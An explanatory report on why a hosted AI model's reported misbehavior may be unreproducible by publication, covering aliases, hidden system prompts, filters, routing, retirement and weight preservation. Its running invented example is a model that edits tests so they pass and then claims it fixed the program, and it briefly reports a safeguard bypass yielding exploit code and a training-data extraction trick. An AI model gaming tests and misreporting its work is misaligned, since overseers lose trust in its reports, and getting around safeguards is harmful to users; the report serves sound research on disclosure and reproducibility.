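# When an AI model changes between a private report of misbehavior and its publication

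## Why a reported behavior may be gone by the time it is published

Researchers inside and outside AI companies test models for misbehavior, such as helping with a crime, inventing facts, copying private data from the training text or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A finding is a report that a given model misbehaved at a given rate under stated conditions. Researchers often send a finding to the model's developer before they publish it, and the time between the two is the notice period. They do this partly so that the developer can repair the model during that period. As a result, a reader who tries the published test on the day the paper appears may be testing a different system from the one in the paper, and may see nothing wrong.

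### What produces a hosted model's answers

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers. They reach it through an app or an API (an interface that programs use to send requests) and don't have their own copy.

A company can change how an AI system answers without changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself. It can change the system prompt, which is the instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the user's text. It can also change the safety filters, which are separate programs that block or alter requests or answers, and the routing rules that send a request to one model or variant rather than another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine model developers and seven companies that host models, adds the documents a system looks up, the tools it can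 use, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. It also includes differences between a company's chatbot and its API, which can behave differently under one model name.

An outside tester sees little of this beyond a name, which may identify a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with its own dated or numbered identifier. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases of the system behind it in that time, so two people who tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart tested different systems.

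Chance adds to the difficulty, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. Many APIs offer settings that reduce this variation, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings work within a snapshot and do not guarantee that the same snapshot stays in service.

A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behavior that the developer does not disclose with a named version and an effective date. The term implies nothing about motive. A developer who tightens a filter overnight to stop a real danger and tells nobody has also made a silent update.

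### Why researchers give notice, and for how long

The custom of reporting a problem privately before publishing it comes from computer security, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability tells the vendor first, the two often agree on a timetable, and the publication includes advice on how to fix the vulnerability or limit the damage. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that attackers can concentrate on a new weakness while defenders are busy with everything else. According to a 2022 report they cite from the security firm Rapid7, attackers used more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Fixing a vulnerability before publication removes this advantage.

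Lent and colleagues advise researchers who write about the security of language models to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, and to say in the paper that they did. But none of the 80 peer-reviewed papers they reviewed reported giving notice, partly because many of those papers attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves.

Some developers also offer no obvious way to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Misbehavior of the model itself was in scope less often than conventional security holes, with harmful output included in 45% of cases and hallucination (confidently invented content) in 17%. According to *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025),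 an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, without a settled process some reports are sent by private email and never heard of again, while others are posted straight to social media.

The disclosure of *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how much can change over a full notice period. The paper describes a side-channel attack on language-model services, which infers private information from indirect traces. This is a weakness of the service rather than misbehavior by a model, but the same delay between report and publication applies. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had defenses in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, and the paper came out in November. All of its results predate the fixes. A reader who tried the attack on OpenAI's service that November would have faced a defense about three months old. Other providers declined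 to act or never answered, so the attack might still have worked on their services.

Researchers sometimes wait to publish until the developer has addressed the problem. Lent and colleagues mention 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who found a way to extract part of a production language model. Carlini's group reported it to OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

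### An invented example

Suppose a research team asks a hosted model to repair a program that fails its tests. In 12 of 200 attempts (6%), the model edits the tests so that they pass, then states that it has repaired the program. The team informs the model's developer a week later. Before publishing, the team does a re-run, repeating the test on what it believes is the same system. This time it makes only 40 attempts, and the behavior does not appear.

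| Date | Event | Days from notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Test: 12 of 200 attempts show the behavior | 7 before |
| 9 March 2026 | Notice to the developer | 0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Re-run: 0 of 40 attempts show it | 42 after |
| 7 June 2026 | Publication | 90 after |

On 7 June, a reader has a paper reporting 6%, a later batch in which the behavior did not appear, and an API that may or may not still serve the 2 March system. None of this is suspicious, since the team followed the usual advice and the developer may have done what the team hoped.

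### Why the old version is hard to keep

If the team had found a flaw in an ordinary program, it could still demonstrate the flaw after the vendor fixed it. Someone who finds a flaw in version 4.2 of a program on a laptop can keep the installer. The old copy still runs after the vendor releases 4.3, so anyone who doubts the report can install both versions and confirm that the flaw occurs only in the old one. Public catalogs of software vulnerabilities benefit from the same stability. Each entry names the affected product in a standard way, and an organization can look up whether it runs that product.

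The developer of a hosted model holds the only copy. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that users cannot readily see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. The company may then be the only party able to confirm that the problem existed. Two years later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still list this difficulty in *FLARE-AI*, which proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws. Any software that runs only on its maker's servers has the same difficulty, and Cattell and colleagues note that the main public catalog of software flaws has few entries for such services.

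Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model, so a team that tested one in March can run the same file in June. The download does not include any system prompt or filters that a company may add to its hosted version, so a finding about the hosted version may not apply to the downloaded model.

Even with a saved copy, a model would be harder to check than the laptop program. A conventional software flaw is usually either present or absent, but people expect a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues argue that a single error often means little unless it is considered alongside the model's other answers. A finding is therefore normally a claim about how often a behavior occurs, and checking it takes many attempts.

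### Three ways to check a finding

A reader who doubts the 6% can re-run the test on the same version, repeat it on another model, or inspect the evidence the team preserved. A change to the model during the notice period affects some of these checks much more than others.

The most direct way to check a reported behavior is to re-run the test on the same version of the model. Readers can also make more attempts than the team did, or change the wording to see what triggers the behavior. A change to the model's weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules can make this check impossible. Retiring the version ends public access to it, so nobody outside the company can re-run the test.

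Researchers can still repeat the test on another model after the developer changes the first one, but this answers a different question. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers in the Stanford HAI article, says that flaws in AI often transfer between systems with similar training data or designs. If a second model also edits the tests, the original report becomes more believable and the problem looks more widespread. If it doesn't, that is very little evidence about what the first model did on 2 March. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests whether the leading models of 2026 still recommend software packages that do not exist, as earlier models did. It finds, as its title indicates, a smaller range but a continuing threat. Such a study can establish that the problem persists in newer models, but it cannot confirm the rate measured in an older one.

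The preserved evidence is whatever the team saved, such as prompts, complete answers, settings, dates, and the code that ran the test, and it stays the same when the model changes. A reader can go through the 12 bad attempts to judge whether the model really edited the tests, and through the other 188 to see whether the team counted fairly. But the reader can't run new tests on the original model. Saved answers alone also don't prove which system produced them, so the reader still has to place some trust in the team.

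This kind of evidence also has to be maintained. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* keeps its raw model responses in a database that verified researchers can request. The history of its public code repository had to be rewritten in November 2026 because a sensitive list had been exposed there by mistake, and references to earlier versions of the code no longer work.

In the invented example, a change made between 9 March and 20 April makes the re-run impossible, but the other two checks are still possible. Only the preserved evidence bears directly on the 6%, and the team had to save it while the old system was still running. If the team kept only a tally, it can't recover the full answers in April.

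### What a failed re-run can mean

The clean batch of 20 April has several possible explanations, and the removal of the behavior is only one of them.

The developer may have removed the behavior, either in response to the notice or through an update already under way for other reasons. The order of events does not show which happened. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow" APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The researchers did not contact the operators during observation because a warning could have altered the behavior under study. Four of the services later ceased, but the researchers did not attribute this to their disclosure because they had no evidence of a causal link.

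The behavior may also be rare and have failed to recur by chance. If the true rate is still 6%, a batch of 40 attempts will come out clean about 8% of the time, which is unlikely but not remarkable. A statistical test can help determine how much weight to give the difference. The type of error also matters. Cattell and colleagues distinguish one-off errors, which fall within a model's normal error rate, from systematic ones, such as the 2023 discovery by Google researchers that ChatGPT began to output its training data when told to repeat a single word forever. When a reliable method like that stops working, it is some evidence that the model has changed, and much stronger evidence than the failure of a scattered error to recur.

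The behavior may also seem to be gone because the team retested under different conditions, such as using the API in March and the app in April. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need the model, the version, the access route and the location, but most report forms cover only the model's name.

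Finally, the first result may have been wrong. A grading script can misread answers, and a team can be mistaken about which model it tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* found shadow APIs that served different models from the ones they advertised, so a finding obtained through one could accurately describe a model the team didn't mean to test. Its authors wrote to researchers whose published code appeared to call such services and suggested checking where the answers came from or re-running the experiments through official channels.

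Outsiders often cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it presented articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. Cattell and colleagues say that these examples are hard to replicate, and that people outside the case cannot tell whether the newspaper selected unusual outputs or ChatGPT had a systematic tendency to memorize.

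## How changes to weights, system prompts and safety filters affect a finding

The part of the system that the developer changed determines how much of a finding readers can still check. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for example through further training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. System-layer changes leave the weights alone but alter what surrounds them, such as the system prompt, the safety filters or the rules for routing requests. The surface layer is where people access the model, such as an app, the developer's own API or another company's servers.

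### New weights under the same name

To change the weights, a developer trains the model further or trains a new one, then tests and deploys the result. Training and testing usually take weeks or longer. Deployment is quick if customers use an alias, because the developer only has to point the alias at the new snapshot.

DeepSeek introduced the alias "deepseek-chat" in May 2024 and kept the name when it moved to its V2.5 model, so that customers' programs would go on working. Aliases are meant to give customers a newer model without their having to edit any code. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a taxonomy of recurring defects in programs that use language models, counts reliance on an alias as a defect because the program's behavior can change without anyone editing it.

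Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. At that rate, a 90-day notice period would contain one or two releases on average, even if nobody had reported anything. A new release soon after a notice is therefore weak evidence that the developer was responding to it. Developers also start work on a release well before it ships, so a report that arrives a month before the release may not have influenced it.

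A model can change while its name stays the same and the program that calls it still runs. DeepSeek lists its releases publicly, so a careful tester can work out from the date which one was in service. But OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT or given them to all users at once, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). Two people who ran the same test on the same day may therefore have used different versions.

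Once the alias points to new weights, nobody can use it to check the original rate. The new weights can raise the rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognize prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023.

A behavior can also persist in a different form after a model's weights change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in an invented start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name, gender and university. In all sixteen runs of the main test, founders from elite universities received more money on average. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. With its 2026 successor, that difference fell to about €9,000, but elite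 founders' lead in funding rate grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who repeated the 2025 test on the new model and compared only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias was gone.

### An edited system prompt

A system prompt is text, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. If a team reports that a model edits tests to make them pass, the developer can add an instruction against this and deploy the new prompt the same day.

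Users of a chat app normally can't see the system prompt. Michaelov and colleagues write that the great majority of chat services keep it hidden, and that Claude is one of the few for which the developer publishes any part of it. If the prompt changed, a tester would notice at most that the answers were different. Even a small change can have a large effect, because language models are very sensitive to small differences in their instructions.

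After a company edits its app's system prompt, nobody outside the company can measure how often the model misbehaves under the old prompt unless they have its text. Testers who use the API usually write their own system prompt, so a change to the app's prompt doesn't affect their results. Someone who saved the app's old prompt can send it through the API to approximate the old conditions, though the app's tools and filters may be missing.

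A program between the tester and the model can also add instructions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of how models answer moral dilemmas, intercepted what Anthropic's and OpenAI's command-line coding tools send along with a question. By default, Anthropic's tool added a 17,766-character software-engineering prompt and descriptions of 30 tools, and OpenAI's added a 21,335-character prompt.

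The researchers also compared answers collected through such tools with answers to the bare questions. The share of answers they could read as a valid choice differed by 41 percentage points for one setting of Claude Haiku 4.5, but by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. They collected the two sets at different times, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Still, a tester who updates such a tool between two runs changes the test, even if the developer changes nothing on its servers.

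### A new or stricter filter

Developers can also add a filter without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter that the company built in response to a report about its model Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

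The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that decides which requests to block. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Facchini, who reviewed six companies' documents, records the case as a new filter with unchanged weights.

Nineteen days passed between the order and the model's return, and Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government. A developer that only makes an existing filter stricter can respond faster, because it doesn't have to train anything.

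A tester may not notice that a request was blocked unless the service announces it. Fable 5 now notifies users when it blocks a request, but not all of its safeguards did so at release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic had dropped a policy that covertly limited the model's use for AI research. A day later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds. Anyone who tested Fable 5's AI research skills on release day may have measured a limited version without knowing it.

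A filter prevents testers from seeing how the model would have answered the blocked requests. If the filter blocks all 40 of a team's attempts, the team has tested only the filter. A re-run should therefore count blocked attempts separately from good answers, so that a stricter filter isn't mistaken for a better-behaved model.

Filters can make a model appear to have been repaired even when nobody has changed anything. Abraham and Bucknall report that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, while OpenAI's own API serves the same models without that filter. If a team tests a model through OpenAI and a reader later repeats the test through Azure, the filter may block requests that gave the team harmful answers.

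### Requests sent to a different model

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable 5 today will therefore mostly get answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a tester who overlooks the notice might see the reported behavior and attribute it to Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 refuses, that tester might conclude that Fable 5 has been trained to refuse.

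A developer can also redirect every request for one model to another, even if the requested model's name includes a version number. This takes little time when both models are already running. On 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

Facchini tested the older model in September and the newer one, under its own name, ten days after the redirect. The advantage for founders from elite universities was about 50% larger in the newer model (0.61 standard deviations, up from 0.41). Anyone who repeated the September test after the redirect, using the same model name, would have reached the newer model. Unless they checked the changelog, they might have concluded that gemini-3.7-flash had become more biased or that the first measurement was wrong.

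Routing is harder to notice when it varies from request to request, for example because a service sends easy questions to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall found no company in their sample whose API responses disclosed which route a request had taken. A reported misbehavior rate of 6% could then be an average over two models that each handle half the requests, one that misbehaves in 12% of its answers and one that never does. If the developer later sends every request to the second model, the misbehavior disappears even though neither model has changed.

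### What a pinned snapshot does and doesn't hold fixed

Testers can avoid a moving alias by requesting a snapshot by its full identifier, a practice called pinning, which *LLM Code Smells* recommends. A team that pins the same snapshot in March and April should reach the same weights both times, as long as the developer still offers that snapshot and has kept its promise not to alter it.

A promise that a model will not change usually covers only part of the system. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model identifier stay the same for as long as the identifier exists. It warns on the same page that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each word from the model's list of likely ones) can change, and that this occasionally causes "minor differences" in behavior. According to Facchini, OpenAI also says that it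 changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

The differences are not always minor. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same questions in June and August 2026, using a pinned identifier. One measure of how far the order of the options swayed the answers fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091, while a measure of how far the wording of the question swayed them stayed at 0.273. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary dilemmas. At the low-effort setting, it wrote out some reasoning before answering in 59% of attempts in June and in none in August.

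The measured fall in the order effect comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, though two larger comparisons showed similar falls. The researchers could not tell which component had changed, and they found no notice of a change. They conclude that pinning a model's weights does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same.

Facchini's evidence covers a longer period but is weaker. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, with identical prompts. Nine measured effects of founders' characteristics, taken together, differed between the two years (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons. None of the nine changes was convincing on its own after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the 2025 program did not save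 the model name the API returned. Facchini notes that an outsider can't tell a change in the surrounding infrastructure from a secret replacement of the model.

Saving the returned model name would have helped only a little. In Facchini's 2026 runs, it matched the requested name in every call, but it would also have matched if the developer had just installed a new filter. The developer supplies this name, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones used in the developer's published safety tests.

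### Narrow and general fixes

A narrow fix stops the reported prompts from producing the behavior but has little other effect. A general fix also works when people reword the request. Developers can make a narrow fix by training the model on the reported examples, adding a line about that case to the system prompt, or setting a filter to recognize the wording.

Suppose a team finds that a hosted model edits the tests in 30% of attempts on 20 prompts the team plans to publish. Before notifying the developer, the team writes 20 more prompts that make similar requests in different words, and keeps them private. It runs 200 attempts on each set before the notice and 200 after the developer's repair. The table shows what the team would see after each kind of repair.

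| Prompts | Before the notice | After a narrow fix | After a general fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Reworded, kept private | 62 of 200 (31%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

After the narrow fix, the model still edits tests about three times in ten when people ask in their own words, but it doesn't misbehave in 200 attempts with the published prompts. A reader who tries only those prompts may wrongly conclude that the developer has removed the behavior or that the team exaggerated it. On those prompts alone, the narrow fix looks slightly better than the general one.

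The team could spot the narrow fix only because it ran the reworded prompts before giving notice. If it had written them afterwards, it would know from the 29% rate that the behavior still exists, but not whether it had become rarer. Keeping prompts private also has a drawback, since a developer who sees more examples can make a better fix. The team can limit this drawback by describing the behavior fully and holding back only some of the wordings.

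Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques. The fix seems broader than a list of forbidden phrases. Anthropic says it trained the classifier on the behavior in the report, and the rise in blocked harmless requests suggests that the classifier affects more than the reported prompts. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. However, none of this evidence shows how often the classifier blocks reworded attempts.

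A developer can have good reasons to start with a narrow fix. It can block a technique that a paper is about to make public, while retraining the model would take much longer. It also interferes less with legitimate work than a wider filter, which caused extra false alarms on Fable 5. Leaving the flaw in place so that readers could reproduce it would put users at risk. A developer may also fix a problem quickly while disagreeing with the researchers about how serious it was. Anthropic considered the behavior in Amazon's report to be routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it blocked the technique anyway.

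### Hidden and removed tendencies

A filter can stop an answer from reaching the user without changing the weights that would produce it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to a small number of trusted organizations. A request that Fable 5 blocks may get a full answer from Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, cites early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable sessions never fall back to Opus, and Fable performs essentially as well as Mythos in those sessions.

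System prompts can hide a tendency in the same way. An instruction not to edit tests may stop a model from editing them in an app, while a business that uses the same model weights through the API with its own prompt still sees the behavior.

Whether a new safety filter undermines a finding depends on what the researchers claimed. They may have claimed something about a product, for example that users of a certain app get edited tests 6% of the time. If the filter reliably stops that, the claim no longer describes the app, and the developer has solved the problem for the app's users. Or they may have claimed something about the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many settings, for example that it cheats when it can't solve a task. A filter is hardly evidence against that. The developer may loosen the filter later, serve the same weights to other customers without it,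 or train its next model from those weights.

The same reasoning limits what the original test could establish. Outsiders can't reliably attribute a hosted product's behavior to the language model inside it, because they can't separate the model from the prompts, filters and tools around it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Perhaps the app's hidden prompt included an instruction to make sure all tests pass before replying, and the model did so in the easiest way. In that case, editing the prompt would remove a cause of the behavior rather than hide a tendency in the model.

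Michaelov and colleagues conclude that outsiders can study a model separately from the product around it only if its weights are open. They accept the use of closed models to show that a behavior can occur. A team with 12 saved examples from a hosted app can therefore show that the product edited tests, even if the team can't tell whether the weights or the hidden prompt caused the edits.

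## Retired versions and continued access for researchers

People can still send requests to a model after its developer edits the system prompt or tightens a filter, even if the answers are different, but not to a version the developer has retired. Retirement is routine and usually unrelated to misbehavior. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of the company's models and their end dates, it retires old models to make room for new ones.

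### How a developer retires a model

The developer first announces a shutdown date and recommends a replacement. The model is then "deprecated", meaning it still works but customers should stop relying on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both post the announcement online and email customers using the model. A team that finished its tests months earlier may not count as a current customer and may not get the email. OpenAI also includes the shutdown date in the information its API returns about a model, so a team can write a short program to check for it.

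A company can restrict access to a model before shutting it down. In June 2024 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer documents. Eleven days later it limited the model to existing users, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of past shutdowns. Researchers who had tested the model could repeat their tests until June 2025, but a reader who had never used it could not run those tests.

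From a model's shutdown date, Anthropic's API returns an error to anyone who requests it. Other companies redirect the old name to a newer model, as Google did with gemini-3.7-flash. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, does the same with older versions of Meta's Llama. Redirection keeps customers' programs running, but an error is safer for someone checking a finding, because nobody can mistake it for an answer from the old model.

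### Notice times compared with the time to publication

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as its coding models, but may give only about two weeks for previews.

A company can retire a model from its app and its API at different times. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It made no change to the API at that time.

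In the invented example from the start of this report, the team gave notice on 9 March, did its re-run on 20 April and published on 7 June. The table shows the earliest date the model could have become unavailable if the developer had happened to announce its retirement on the day it received the notice.

| Type of model | Length of notice | Earliest shutdown | Compared with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
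| OpenAI preview model | About 2 weeks | 23 March | 76 days before |
| Model in the ChatGPT app (the January 2026 case) | 15 days | 24 March | 75 days before |
| Anthropic public model | 60 days | 8 May | 30 days before |
| OpenAI specialized variant | 3 months | 9 June | 2 days after |
| OpenAI generally available model | 6 months | 9 September | 94 days after |

With 60 days' notice, the team could still do its re-run in April, but no reader could repeat the test on the day the paper came out. Peer review can add months. If the team sent its paper to a journal on 7 June and the review took six months, it would end in December, when all five models might be unavailable. If a referee asked for one more experiment in the autumn, the team couldn't run it.

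Developers sometimes give more notice than their minimum. Anthropic gave 189 days for Claude 3 Opus, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API, although it promises six months for generally available models, which both appear to be. Its list gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it, and a report of serious misbehavior could be such a case.

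A team can partly plan around this. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, so an eleven-month-old model is much more likely than a new one to be retired before a finding about it is published. The company also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5 that date is 9 June 2027, a year after release, but this did not prevent the export-control suspension three days after the model's release.

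### Why retirement is different from a fix

Outsiders can test a repaired model to see whether the behavior has become rarer, but they cannot test a retired one. Shutting a model down is no evidence that anyone removed the behavior, because the old weights would presumably behave as they did before if somebody ran them. But nobody outside the company can show that the behavior is still there.

Testing the recommended replacement doesn't show whether the retired version behaved as reported, because the replacement is a different model. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a closed model expires when the model is retired, because nobody can replicate it. They give the example of the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the study of prime numbers, neither of which is still available.

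Retiring a version protects people who would otherwise have used it, and a developer can fairly say so when asked about a finding. But the finding may still matter to others. OpenAI, for example, offers some customers dedicated capacity, which can let them keep using a model after its public shutdown.

A model's retirement soon after a private report, like a new release, is weak evidence that the developer was reacting to the report, especially if the model was already old.

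### When another company still hosts the model

A model can remain available through another company after its developer removes it from its own API. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from many developers, was scheduled to keep it until 10 September, 143 days later. They found a longer gap for a model from the developer Cohere, which left Cohere's API in September 2025 and stayed on Bedrock until August 2026.

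The Haiku gap is long enough that a team that privately reported a finding on 20 April could have waited 90 days, published on 19 July, and still left readers 53 days to try the test on Bedrock.

Which retirement dates apply depends on the platform. Anthropic's dates hold on the platform it runs on AWS, while Bedrock sets separate ones. Google Cloud likewise offers some Claude models that Anthropic manages and others that Google manages. Microsoft keeps its own list for the OpenAI models on Azure, and in 2025 it warned that some models there are retired without a deprecation period first.

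Suppose the team found that the model edited tests in 12 of 200 attempts through the developer's own API, and a reader gets 11 of 200 on a second host. The reader's result strongly supports the finding, because two companies' servers would be unlikely to produce the same odd behavior at nearly the same rate unless the model itself tended toward it.

A result of 0 of 200 would be much harder to interpret. The second host may apply a filter that the developer didn't, as Azure does with OpenAI's models. It may also run the weights at a different numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but Groq does not. Or something on the developer's own servers, such as a hidden instruction, may have caused the original behavior. An outside reader can't tell which of these explanations is right,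 so a clean result on a second host doesn't refute the original one.

The reader also has to trust that the second host is running the same weights. Of the services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Replicate offers a way to check. It keeps old versions available and labels each one with a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents that changes if any of them change. Someone who wrote down the hash in March can confirm in September that they are testing an identical copy.

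### OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex

The best-known case of short notice is Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs. (OpenAI has since reused the name for newer coding models.) On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published that week, counted 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The true number was probably higher, because the search covered only one online archive and missed unfinished work. Anyone who doubted a result in these papers, whether or not it concerned misbehavior, had three days to check it before access to Codex ended.

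OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5. AI Snake Oil pointed out that researchers couldn't use the newer model to check old results, because a different answer wouldn't show whether the original paper was wrong.

After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex. AI Snake Oil objected that the company would decide which applicants to approve, without explaining who counted as a researcher or how long applicants would wait. OpenAI offered the access only "for a limited period of time" and didn't say how long.

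The main Codex model outlasted its first shutdown date. OpenAI listed it again in July 2023, with a new shutdown date of 4 January 2024. This is consistent with approved researchers having used it until then, although the list doesn't show who had access. OpenAI's current minimum of three months' notice for specialized models is a large improvement on three days, but users still lose the model when the notice period ends.

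### Saved weights and Claude 3 Opus

A developer can shut a model down without deleting it. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* recounts that on 4 November 2025, Anthropic published a commitment to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models the company uses heavily in-house from that date on. Anthropic said this would let it make past models available again.

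Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't by itself let outside readers send the model requests, but it keeps a check possible in principle. If a finding became important in a lawsuit or an official inquiry, Anthropic could run the old weights again or let someone else do so. Deleting the weights would permanently rule this out.

Anthropic went further with Claude 3 Opus, which it released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. It kept this model available partly because researchers found it especially interesting to study. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of its Claude app can still choose the model, and that others can request API access. The company says it intends to grant these requests liberally. Someone who doubts a 2024 finding about the model can therefore still try to repeat the test.

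Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for every model, but it accepts requests for API access to "certain retired models" at its standard prices. This is separate from its program of free credits for safety researchers, which covers current models. A reader interested in some other retired Claude model has to apply to find out whether it is available.

### Objections to keeping old versions available

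The main objection to keeping retired models available is cost, which Anthropic says grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Computers reserved for a rarely used model can't run a newer one that is in greater demand.

Keeping a retired version available also raises security concerns. People who want to misuse a model may prefer an old version whose weaknesses are already public. If the old version has a known harmful behavior, keeping it open to everyone so that researchers can verify the behavior exposes ordinary users to it.

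A developer could avoid the running costs by publishing the old weights for anyone to download. Researchers would then have permanent access, but the developer could never withdraw the copies or add a filter to them. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* notes that access through an online interface makes misuse substantially easier to prevent.

A more limited option is to keep old versions open only to researchers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. This protects ordinary users, who could no longer reach the model. It also reduces the security risk, since the developer knows who is sending each request and can block them.

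The suspension of Fable 5 shows one practical advantage of knowing who the users are. The export controls barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the government approved a set of US organizations to use the related model Mythos 5 again on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned to the public.

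Vetting answers the cost objection less well, because the developer has to keep computers ready even for a handful of users. Still, checking a finding doesn't require a permanent service. The team in the example made 200 attempts, and a skeptical reader might make a few thousand. A developer could load an old model for a few days when somebody has a test to run, and charge for it.

Deciding who vets researchers is harder. If the developer does it, the developer controls who may check findings about its own products, which was one of the complaints about Codex in 2023. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had refused a critic for good reasons or bad ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers commit to keeping earlier versions available for some reasonable period and give assurances people can trust. The researchers knew of no developer that did all of this.

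### Old weights with new prompts and filters

A reader who gets access to the old weights may still not have the old system, which also included the system prompt, filters and tools. If the developer didn't keep those, it can't reconstruct the original conditions and may be unable to explain why an app behaved as it did.

Claude 3 Opus in the Claude app today still uses the 2024 weights, but the system prompt and filters around them may be newer. If the model now refuses a request it answered in 2024, a change to the system prompt or filters may be the reason.

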